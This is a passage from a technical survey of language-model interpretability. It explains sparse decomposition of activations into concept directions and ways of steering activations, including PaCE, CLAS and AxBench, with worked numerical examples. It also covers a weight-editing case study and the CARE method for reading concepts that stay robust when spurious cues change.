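None of these methods finds the right answer in the example. The largest dot product is 2.6, for cat. Subtracting 2.6v₁ leaves (0, 0.8), whose dot products are 0.8 with formal and 0.64 with happy. Greedy pursuit therefore chooses formal and stops at

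h = 2.6v₁ + 0.8v₂.

The fit is exact, but it makes the text appear to be formal and not happy. Refitting doesn't help, because 2.6 and 0.8 are already the best amounts for these two directions. The mistake was choosing the formal direction, and a greedy method never replaces a direction it has chosen with a better one.

### The L1 penalty and nonnegative amounts

An L1 method fits all the directions at once. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) describes one such method, basis pursuit, which looks for the exact fit with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| + …. The true answer has the lower total, 2 + 1 = 3, compared with 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4 for the greedy answer, so it is the better of the two by the L1 criterion.

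It also has to beat every other exact fit. Since v₃ = 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂, any amount t of happy can replace some cat and some formal, which gives

h = (2.6 − 0.6t)v₁ + (0.8 − 0.8t)v₂ + tv₃.

If negative amounts are allowed, t can be any number. At t = 2, for example, the text contains 1.4 units of cat, 2 of happy and −0.8 of formal. Requiring every amount to be zero or more restricts t to values between 0 and 1. The total is then 3.4 − 0.4t, which is smallest at t = 1, the true answer.

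Researchers usually allow a small error and minimise ‖h − x₁v₁ − x₂v₂ − …‖² plus a penalty of λ times the total of the amounts. The penalty makes the amounts too small, as it does in an SAE. With λ = 0.4, the result is 1.875 of cat and 0.875 of happy, but refitting these two directions without the penalty restores 2 and 1. The directions should all have length 1, or the penalty would favour the longer ones.

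| Method | Cat | Formal | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Projection | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Greedy pursuit | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Smallest L1 total, exact fit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | 1.875 | 0 | 0.875 |

*Beyond Nyquist* (2009) advises that greedy methods tend to work well when very few components are present, and that L1 methods are usually stronger otherwise. The results in PaCE, where Luo and colleagues used decompositions to make a model's answers safer, fit this pattern. Orthogonal matching pursuit with 50 concepts took 0.045 seconds per decomposition, about a ninth of the time an L1-based method took, but its safety score was 63.1%, compared with 72.0% for the L1-based method. With 200 concepts, it scored 70.8% but was slower than the L1-based method.

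The nonnegativity constraint makes sense for a concept like cats, which is either absent from a text or present to some degree, but it makes less sense for a difference between activations. The direction from rude to kind should contain a negative amount of rudeness, and a nonnegative decomposition can't represent that unless the inventory has a separate direction for the opposite of rudeness. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) compared the activations of SAE latents on contrasting prompts. For every behaviour it tested, about half of the 100 latents that differed most had negative differences. Simply passing the steering vector through the SAE's encoder would miss these negative differences.

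The same issue arises when researchers subtract an average activation before decomposing, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* does to remove what many inputs share. A negative amount then means that the activation contains less of the concept than average.

### Why an exact fit is not enough

The L1 method found the right concepts in the example only because the text happened to contain cat and happy. Another text could contain 2.6 units of cat and 0.8 of formal and have the same activation, (2.6, 0.8). The L1 method would still return cat and happy, which would be wrong for this text, while greedy pursuit would correctly return cat and formal. Both decompositions fit the activation exactly and use two concepts, so no algorithm could tell from the activation alone which text produced it.

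This happens because the happy direction overlaps heavily with the other two. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* cites a result by Joel Tropp that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the sparsest exact decomposition if the overlaps are small enough. In its usual form, the guarantee covers k active concepts if

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2,

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. In the example μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers only one active concept. With μ = 0.1 it covers five, and covering 25 would require μ to be below about 0.02. It is a worst-case guarantee, and pursuit often succeeds outside it. But an inventory with entries for both "love" and "affection" will be nowhere near 0.02.

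*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) casts doubt on whether language models meet such conditions, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. One proposed solution is to change the model instead of the algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning a language model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations are sparse sums of directions with little overlap. Each activation then has a unique decomposition, but the results apply to the altered model, not the original.

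Learning the dictionary from data adds uncertainty. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that when concepts are correlated or hierarchical, substantively different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations with low error. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different concepts and different amounts. An incomplete inventory can also cause errors. If the example's inventory had no direction for happy, the only possible answer would be 2.6 of cat and 0.8 of formal, and the perfect fit would hide the omission.

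A large enough set of directions, such as the full set of J-lens vectors, can fit any activation exactly, even if the directions are random. A random dictionary of the same size, limited to the same number of active directions, is therefore a useful baseline. Researchers can also decompose activations from texts whose concepts they know, and check whether the decomposition stays much the same when they change the algorithm or remove a few unrelated entries from the inventory.

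Even a correct decomposition, like a list of J-lens tokens, doesn't show how the concepts relate. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences that differed in who did something to whom, decomposing activations from three open models into J-lens vectors using orthogonal matching pursuit with nonnegative coefficients. A linear probe identified a person's role almost perfectly from the full activations. Its accuracy was close to chance on the part that the J-lens vectors reconstructed, and lower than on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" may therefore have nearly the same decomposition. An inventory with separate directions for a person who acts and a person who is acted on might do better, but a list of ordinary words doesn't contain them.

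### Removing part of an activation

A decomposition also lets researchers subtract one concept without changing the others, which was PaCE's main purpose. To remove happiness from the example, they subtract 1 unit of v₃, which leaves (2, 0), or 2 units of cat. Subtracting the whole projection of 2.2 would leave (1.28, −0.96), which has too little cat and a negative reading for formality. The greedy decomposition contains no happy, so researchers using it would remove nothing.

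PaCE computes the amounts by minimising

½‖h − x₁v₁ − x₂v₂ − …‖² + α(τ(|x₁| + |x₂| + …) + ½(1 − τ)(x₁² + x₂² + …)),

where α sets the overall penalty and τ divides it between the L1 total and the squares. The squared term tends to spread the weight over very similar directions, such as "love" and "affection", instead of picking one almost arbitrarily. Negative amounts are allowed. GPT-4 decides in advance which concepts are undesirable for a given task, and the method subtracts those parts at each layer. It keeps whatever the inventory failed to explain, since this may include grammar and other things the model needs.

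Luo and colleagues measured the sentiment of the models' answers about different social groups. In the 7-billion-parameter model, PaCE raised the score for non-negative sentiment from 51.5% to 66.2% for gender and from 56.4% to 69.9% for nationality. Removing a projection instead gave 54.9% and 60.1%. Using PaCE to make answers safer lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.4% to 37.1% in the smaller model and from 54.9% to 54.1% in the larger one. In the smaller model, each token also took about three times as long to produce.

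These results don't isolate the benefit of decomposition, because PaCE removed 50 concepts and the simpler methods removed only one. Luo and colleagues explain that subtracting 50 concepts without a decomposition would change the activation too much. In their breakdown of the safety gains, moving from a small set of emotions to 10,000 concepts raised the score from 50.2% to 57.6%. Removing the top 50 concepts produced the largest single gain, from 65.1% to 76.5%.

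The 2026 successor compared a named dictionary with an SAE initialized with the same directions. All three models tested gave safer answers with the SAE. The one based on Qwen2.5 scored 0.990 on a safety benchmark with the SAE, 0.771 with the named dictionary, and 0.442 unmodified. The SAE also preserved more of that model's accuracy on university-level questions, which was 52.1% with the SAE, 49.6% with the named dictionary, and 54.6% unmodified. The learned directions probably fit the model's activations better than the averages they started from, but training also weakened their connection to the original names.

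## Steering with a direction

PaCE steers a model by subtracting concepts from its activations. There are several other ways to steer with a unit vector v, which differ in how far they move an activation h along v and in what they do to the rest of h.

### Four operations

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount:

h′ = h + αv.

Removing a projection takes out whatever lies along v:

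h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Setting a projection gives every activation the same reading, c:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v.

Setting c = 0 removes the component along v, which isn't always the same as making the concept absent. If v·h averages 2 on texts without the concept, 0 is unusually low and 2 is the better target. Clamping an SAE latent, as Templeton and colleagues did in Claude 3 Sonnet, is similar but uses the encoder's reading in place of v·h.

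Rotation changes the angle between h and v and keeps the length of h. Let r be that length, and let p be the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to v. For a target cosine similarity γ,

h′ = r(γv + √(1 − γ²) p).

Here is what each operation does to h = (3, 4) when v = (1, 0):

| Operation | Result | Reading | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 53° |
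| Add 5v | (8, 4) | 8 | 8.94 | 27° |
| Remove the projection | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 90° |
| Set the projection to 5 | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.40 | 39° |
| Rotate to 27° | (4.47, 2.24) | 4.47 | 5 | 27° |

Addition and rotation give activations with the same direction here, but addition leaves the second entry at 4, while rotation reduces it to 2.24. If the second entry represented the topic of the text, rotation would weaken that representation by almost half. Addition also has diminishing returns. Adding another 5 to the first entry gives (13, 4), which turns the activation by only about 9 degrees, compared with 27 for the first addition.

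### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually steer at the middle layers, for the reasons given in the discussion of layer sweeps. They also have to choose which tokens to change. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) adds the vector at every token of the prompt, which affects the reply through the model's attention to those tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) changes every token while the model writes, which sustains the steering through a long reply but probably gives errors more chances to build up.

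The strength also needs a scale. Wu and colleagues multiply a steering factor by the largest reading of the concept in their evaluation data, rather than making the push a fraction of the activation's length. A factor of 1 therefore corresponds to a very strong natural example.

If the strength is too low, the output doesn't visibly change. If it is too high, the model starts to repeat words related to the concept, and eventually writes nonsense. Wu and colleagues found that raising the factor always made replies less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers they tested, it also made the concept itself less apparent beyond a certain point. (Hewitt's direction that produced four different tasks at four strengths is a more extreme case of strength changing what a push does.)

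### Why strong steering causes repetition

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the repetition with a simplified model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, the network has learned its training data perfectly, and the steering vector is a difference in means. Under these assumptions, steering changes the probability of a token z from p(z) to something proportional to

p(z) · exp(αM(z)),

where M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus the average after contexts without it.

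Suppose a model steered towards joy can write only three tokens. "Happy" has M = 2, "ecstatic" has M = 3 and "table" has M = 0. Their probabilities change as follows:

| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% | 0.05% |

As the steering strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths than tokens of the target concept. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The total probability of the concept rises along an S-shaped curve, so a measure of joy in the text would keep improving even as the model's vocabulary shrank to one word.

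Real transformers also normalise the final activation, so for very large α the token scores approach those of the steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. The researchers tested 11 language models on 12 concepts and found the same rise and fall. At an extreme strength, the most likely tokens for joy included "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for mathematics included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated without expressing the concept.

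Steering also raises the model's average loss on ordinary text. For small α, the increase in the simplified model is

½α² × (the average variance of M(z) over the tokens the model might write),

so half the strength costs about a quarter as much. Measurements on a million tokens of web text had this shape near zero and levelled off at extreme strengths. Some increase is unavoidable, since any change to a well-trained model's predictions makes them worse on average for the text it was trained on. It doesn't follow that the steered replies are worse for their purpose.

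One suggested way to choose α has two steps. The first is to find the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. The second is to maximise the presence of the concept below that strength, while keeping the increase in loss within a fixed amount. The concept's presence peaks at different strengths for different prompts, so the best α for one prompt may be wrong for another.

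Sometimes no steering strength works because the direction is poor. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a vector's success often depends more on the dataset used to build it than on the model. It examines measures of how well the examples separate, such as the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that separation along the difference in means predicts how well a behaviour can be steered. Both measures are available before steering, so they are a quick way to reject a bad set of examples.

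### Angle and length

Adding a direction changes both the angle and the length of an activation, and a single number, α, controls both changes. Aparin and Gaintseva tried to separate the effects of these changes in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

Linear probes were about as accurate on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that received only the length were close to chance. This suggests that an activation's length contains little information about the concept, which supports steering by rotation, since rotation changes the angle and keeps the length the same.

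The researchers then compared rotation with an addition that reaches the same angle at every token. If q is the length of the part of h perpendicular to v, the strength needed is

α = γq / √(1 − γ²) − v·h.

For (3, 4) and γ = 0.894, this gives 5, as in the table above. Rotation steered more effectively than addition at low strengths, but damaged the model much more at high strengths. There, it greatly increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

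To isolate the effect of length, the researchers rotated each activation and then multiplied it by a number β. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity stayed within about 2.5 points. The best β could be higher than 1.2, which was the largest value they tried and gave the lowest perplexity in every test at γ = 0.7. For comparison, adding a multiple of v to a perpendicular activation to reach γ = 0.7 makes the activation 1.4 times as long.

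Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold both the concept and everything else. That can't be the whole explanation in models that normalise the residual stream before each layer, because the next layer receives the same input from (8, 4) as from (4.47, 2.24). Length still matters because the same addition from a later layer turns a shorter vector further. These additions may be unreliable when the layers compute them from an unusual input.

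They also found that adding a fixed vector and then restoring the activation's original length had much the same effect as adding the vector alone, which is hard to reconcile with a large role for length. The safest conclusion is that keeping the length constant does not reliably protect the model, and that lengthening activations is worth trying when rotating them by a large angle. The experiments steered only one layer, at 75% of the depth, so the best combination of angle and length may differ at other layers.

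### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering vectors with the ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour. They sampled 500 concepts from the same descriptions of SAE latents they used for their larger inventory. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31.

GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, and the negative examples were the studied model's ordinary responses to other instructions. The test set for detection also contained hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative could be a text about savings accounts.

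The steering test used ten everyday instructions per concept and 14 steering factors. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion gives an overall score of zero. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best factor, and the other five to measure the score.

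The prompting method added a prompt that a language model had written for the concept. The fine-tuning methods included LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small additions to a model's weights, and LoReFT, a form of ReFT (representation fine-tuning) that trains small changes to the model's activations. The table gives averages over both models and all the layers tested.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
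|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting and fine-tuning beat every steering vector on average. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close. It trains one unit vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. During training, the average of the highest readings in a text sets how strongly the vector is added, and gradient descent makes the example responses more probable. ReFT-r1 nearly matched prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model (0.633 against 0.698), but it fell well behind on the 9B model, where prompting scored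 about 1.07. Larger models follow written instructions better, which doesn't help a steering vector.

The difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were among the best methods for detection, with no significant gap between them. Vocabulary explains much of the high scores, since word counts alone reached 0.914. The methods differed more on a harder version of the test, in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference in means, from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts, and from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAE latents.

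SAEs did badly at both tasks. Choosing the latent that best separated the labelled examples fixed detection but didn't improve steering, which is more evidence that a direction that detects a concept well may not steer well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the latents' descriptions are partly to blame, because they tend to focus on individual tokens. If a latent's description is wrong, steering with it will produce the wrong concept, however good its direction is. For the 2B model, the SAEs also came from the version without instruction tuning.

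The benchmark is also a weak test of principal components, which scored 0.105 for steering and 0.652 for detection. The method, as tested, subtracted the average from the positive examples and took the direction in which they varied most. That direction may be unrelated to what separates them from the negative examples.

### Changes since AxBench

The trained steering vector came last in the original 2025 benchmark, with a score near zero, but this now looks like a result of how Wu and colleagues trained and scaled it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a fixed shift of the activations for each of the 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The shifts scored 0.867, and LoRA scored 0.914 in the same experiment. LoRA also scored much higher than in the original benchmark, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but the gap between the shifts and LoRA is about 5%, far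 smaller than before.

A trained vector depends on both the operation that applies it and the objective used to train it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats these two choices separately, since they are easy to confuse. The language-modelling objective maximises the probability of responses that contain the concept, and works with any operation. Reference-free preference steering (RePS) trains the vector so that adding it makes the model prefer a response with the concept over a neutral one. RePS also trains the vector to suppress the concept when the projection onto it is removed. If two trained vectors differ in both operation and objective, comparing them can't show which choice mattered.

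*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations. On the layer 20 tasks for both Gemma models, it beat prompting, several versions of LoRA and the earlier steering methods, which reverses AxBench's main result for those tasks. However, the method needs a working prompt to imitate. Combining a prompt with steering also made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, but made some models somewhat less coherent.

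SAEs may still help to clean up directions from labelled examples. To denoise concept vectors, Zhao and colleagues use an SAE to rebuild each example's activation, scaling up the latents that best separate examples with the concept from those without it. They then compute a difference in means or a probe from the rebuilt activations. This raised steering success by 4–16% across six concepts. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so the smallest gain amounts to at most two prompts, but the improvement was consistent.

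*Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It chooses a steering strength for each pair of latent and label, and treats successful steering as confirmation that the label is right. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, so any improvement more likely comes from better labels than from better tuning of the strength.

AxBench also measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks only fluency and whether the response follows the instruction. A vector could make the model worse at arithmetic or at other languages without lowering its AxBench score. Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of behaviour and up to 32 languages, but each measures only some of the possible damage.

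### Strength that depends on context

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* addresses the weakness of a fixed strength with CLAS, a method from April 2026 that computes the strength from the activation itself:

h′ = h + (s·h + b)v.

The direction v comes from labelled examples, as usual. Each layer has its own sensing vector s and number b. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained s and b for all layers together to make a few example responses more probable.

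Some of the earlier operations are special cases of this formula, which adds a fixed vector when s = 0 and sets the projection to c when s = −v and b = c. Training can also produce strengths that depend on something other than the concept being steered. For instance, a sensing vector could detect the end of a question, so that the formula pushes towards step-by-step reasoning only there.

The researchers tested CLAS on 11 tasks in four models. For most tasks, they used 200 labelled prompts to find the direction and only ten example responses to train the sensing vectors. They compared CLAS with steering at fixed strengths, using directions from recursive feature machines (RFMs) and random directions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks.

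| Model | RFM, fixed | RFM, CLAS | Random, fixed | Random, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 22.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 35.6% | 65.6% |

CLAS raised accuracy by 35 points for avoiding repetition and 34 for step-by-step arithmetic, but by only 1.5 for positive sentiment, and it was about 5 points worse for making prose grandiloquent. A fixed strength is presumably fine for style, which should be the same throughout a reply. Tuning CLAS took under three minutes for the Qwen model, compared with about an hour for a search over fixed strengths, because its tuning doesn't require generating and judging responses.

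These gains don't come from context alone, because CLAS also learned a separate rule for each layer, while the fixed method used one strength for all layers. Another adaptive method, which only decides when to apply a shared strength, did no better overall than a fixed one. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) found a smaller benefit from adapting the strength. Its method scales selected entries of the activation. Accuracy in Gemma-2-9B fell by 0.92 points when every entry used the same strength, by 1.91 points when a fixed vector replaced the scaling, and by 4.88 points when the method selected entries at random.

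Successful steering with a direction doesn't show that the model represents the concept along that direction. In the Qwen model, a random direction with a trained strength beat the RFM direction with a fixed one, although the model probably didn't represent step-by-step reasoning along an arbitrary vector. The random direction worked because the sensing vectors had learned when and how strongly to steer, and later layers responded usefully.

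Averaged over ten of the tasks, CLAS also did better than LoRA and ReFT in three of the four models, but worse than both in the smallest. Its more distinctive advantage is that the same direction can also be used for monitoring. The researchers projected activations onto each method's direction and trained a simple classifier on the result. Averaged over layers, the RFM directions detected the concepts with 93–97% accuracy. LoRA's directions reached 70–74% and ReFT's 68–74%, only slightly better than the 66–68% for random directions.

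That comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because it tests only the direction that LoRA or ReFT adds to the activation. As with "cat" and "happy", a vector that is good for adding a concept can be poor for measuring it. The gap is also smaller at each method's best layer, where LoRA reaches 90–97% and the RFM 98–99%. Still, fine-tuning is unlikely to provide a single vector that works for both steering and monitoring a model.

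### A weight edit that amounted to steering

The same formula appeared in a November 2026 experiment on weight editing. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights without training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as a language model directly reading and writing neural network weights.

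*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the edit step by step. The small model often got stuck repeating the same lines, and 93% of its MATH-500 answers reached the length limit without finishing. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a passage of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference in means between the two kinds of text gave a unit vector u for looping.

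Astra then changed the output weights of the feed-forward parts of two layers. These weights hold the fixed vector wⱼ that each neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The edit replaces each chosen vector with

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u.

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along the looping direction, so this is the removal of a projection. Astra's final edit used α = 6. A neuron that had written 0.5 along u for each unit of activation now writes −2.5, which pushes the model away from looping. At each token, the edit adds

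(k·a)u

to the stream, where a lists the activations of the layer's neurons and k holds one number per neuron, −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited ones and zero for the rest. The direction is fixed and the strength depends linearly on the current activations, as in CLAS.

The unedited model answered about 9% of training problems correctly. Editing every neuron in the two layers raised this to 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3, while a random direction gave 12.5%. Editing only the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most strongly along u during loops, with α = 6, gave 55%. The random-direction result shows that the choice of direction mattered here, whereas CLAS could use random directions.

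Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering, and improved it further by training a sensing vector for the same direction. Two of them had also worked on CLAS, which gave them a reason to see the resemblance, but the formula makes it hard to dispute. They credit Astra with one real insight, that directions from its short artificial texts worked substantially better than directions from the small model's own loops. Barry also found that the artificial texts worked better, but by a smaller margin, with MATH-500 scores of 51.7% and 47.8%.

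Barry also replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the strengths with a linear program, which finds the smallest set of changes that pushes looping tokens away from u and barely moves productive ones. The resulting edit matched Astra's while changing eight neurons per layer instead of 64. None of these edits taught the model any mathematics. Astra's attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, made no meaningful difference.

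### Steering towards several concepts

The obvious way to combine concepts is to add their vectors:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂.

If two directions overlap, pushing along one also changes the reading along the other. The directions for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6, so adding 1 of each raises both readings by 1.6. Adding 0.625 of each raises both by exactly 1. But if the model itself adds these vectors when the concepts are present, adding 1 of each is right, because a real text with one more unit of each concept would also raise both readings by 1.6.

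Removing concepts one after another can fail for the same reason. Starting from (2.6, 0.8), removing the projection onto cat leaves (0, 0.8). Removing the projection onto happy then gives about (−0.38, 0.29), which has a negative reading for cat. Removing both together requires

h′ = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh,

where the columns of V are the two directions. This takes out everything in the plane they span, so it removes more of the activation with every concept on the list.

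Adding many concepts also makes the total push large, as steering many layers does. If a single push of length 5 already makes the text repetitive, each concept in a combination needs a lower strength than it would alone.

Sometimes a steering vector combines several concepts, and the researcher wants only one. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs token activations from positive texts with nearby activations from negative texts, and trains an SAE on the differences. Each of the SAE's decoder vectors is a candidate for one part of the original steering vector, and steering with it shows what that part does. For a politeness vector, this might separate formal wording from friendliness.

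Even steering towards one concept can change others. The CLAS paper steered models towards one task at a time, such as step-by-step arithmetic, and measured performance on all 11 tasks. General instruction following suffered very little, but performance on some narrow tasks fell sharply, so a broad benchmark could miss most of the damage. Varying the steering strength within a reply can limit such conflicts. In one test, a model had to fill two fields of a structured record, one with a more positive version of a text and the other with a more negative one. A fixed strength could only push both fields the same way. CLAS used a single sentiment direction at each layer, pushing forwards in one field and backwards in the other, and left the copied original and the format intact.

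## Testing whether a direction stands for its concept

A direction named "plural" might separate plural from singular sentences in its test set and still represent sentence length, a relative clause or the model's guess about the next verb. It might also steer well for reasons that have little to do with its name, as random directions did in the CLAS experiments once the researchers trained their strengths. No single test rules out every such explanation, so researchers need several. Roughly in order of effort, they are:

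| Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples | The direction fits accidents of the training examples |
| New sources and styles | It depends on a cue that accompanies the concept in one dataset |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure would find a "good" direction for any labels |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of that size has the same effect |
| Related concepts | It represents a broader or neighbouring concept |
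| Removal | The model works just as well without it |
| Behavioural effect | Changing the reading has no effect on the output, or the wrong one |

### New sources and styles

Held-out examples reveal overfitting, but they usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its confounds. These confounds, also called spurious correlations, are links that hold in one set of texts but aren't part of the concept. Researchers look for them by testing the direction on texts where the link is absent or reversed.

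Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, did this for grammatical number. They used sentence openings whose subjects call for a singular verb such as "is" or a plural one such as "are". Some openings were simple ("The grandfather") and others had a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In the training set, 95% of the singular openings were simple and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. The researchers computed directions from the activation at the last token, then tested them with this link kept, removed and reversed. These are the accuracies at layer 10 of Gemma-2B:

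| Method | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 92.5% | 51.2% | 9.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 94.3% | 82.0% | 68.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 93.3% | 54.3% | 12.8% |

A direction that detected only relative clauses would score 95%, 50% and 5%, which is almost exactly what the difference in means scored. The share of openings with a clause is 5% among the singular ones and 95% among the plural ones, so if the two differences simply add,

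Δμ = Δ(number) + 0.9 · Δ(clause).

A relative clause changes the last token and the syntax around it, so its term is probably much longer than the other. An ordinary held-out test would have given a score of 93% and would not have revealed the problem.

### CARE

CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction) is the method that Karlekar and colleagues propose for this problem. Each training example needs a label for its context z, here the sentence type, as well as for the concept. CARE learns a shared direction w₀ of length 1 and a further vector w_z for each context, and keeps only the part of w_z that is perpendicular to w₀:

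r_z = w_z − (w_z·w₀)w₀.

It then scales this residual to length 1. The shared direction should represent what the concept has in common across contexts, and the residual should represent what is particular to one of them. The method predicts the label from a combined score,

c = w₀·h + r_z·h + b,

which it turns into a probability as logistic regression does. Leaving out the residual gives the shared score, s = w₀·h + b′, which needs no context label at test time.

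Let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a score gives to the correct label. Training minimises

L = λ₁ · avg ℓ(c) + λ₂ · avg ℓ(r_z·h) + λ₃ · Ω,

where the averages give every context equal weight. The joint loss, ℓ(c), trains the shared direction and the residuals together. The environment signal loss, ℓ(r_z·h), makes each residual predict the label alone, so that it can't become uninformative. The optional penalty Ω is large when the shared score works better in some contexts than in others. One version of Ω is the variance of the shared score's loss across contexts, and another is the worst context's loss minus the average.

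With the joint loss alone, the shared direction had an average validation accuracy of 79.4% across ten combinations of task, model and layer. Adding the environment signal loss raised the average to 83.5%. The worst-minus-average penalty gave an improvement of about 5 points over a tuned version without it. For grammatical number in Gemma-2B, however, the joint loss alone did better in validation.

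The shared direction seems to depend less on the context labels than the design suggests. The researchers flipped a random half of these labels in training, which made them useless. In Ministral-3B, the shared direction still scored 75.0% on the reversed test, compared with 77.6% with correct labels, and in GPT-2 its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0%. Perhaps the residuals come to represent sentence type, the easier cue, and the shared direction has to rely on number because it is perpendicular to them. That would also explain why adding the residual lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on the reversed test from 68.5% to 12.8%.

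CARE still needs context labels for training, and its combined score also needs them at test time. Someone must therefore already suspect the spurious cue and have found at least a few counterexamples. If every plural opening had a relative clause, no method could distinguish grammatical number from sentence type.

The comparison also leaves out a simple alternative that uses the same labels. Computing the difference in means separately for each sentence type and averaging the two differences would cancel the clause term. This estimate would be noisy, because the 600 training examples include only about 15 of each rare combination, but comparing it with CARE would show how much the rest of CARE contributes.

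### How well CARE reads and steers

Karlekar and colleagues also tested recognition of harmful requests and toxic statements, for a total of 30 settings across four models. CARE had the best accuracy in 28 of them. (This counts whichever of its two scores did better in each setting, and a user would have to choose one in advance.)

For toxicity, the contexts were the groups of people the statements described. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people and 5% were about each of seven other groups. CARE was the most accurate method in all nine toxicity settings. In Ministral-3B, for example, it scored 83.1% when all the groups were equally common, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative. Its shared direction was the most accurate in 11 of 15 tests on groups absent from training.

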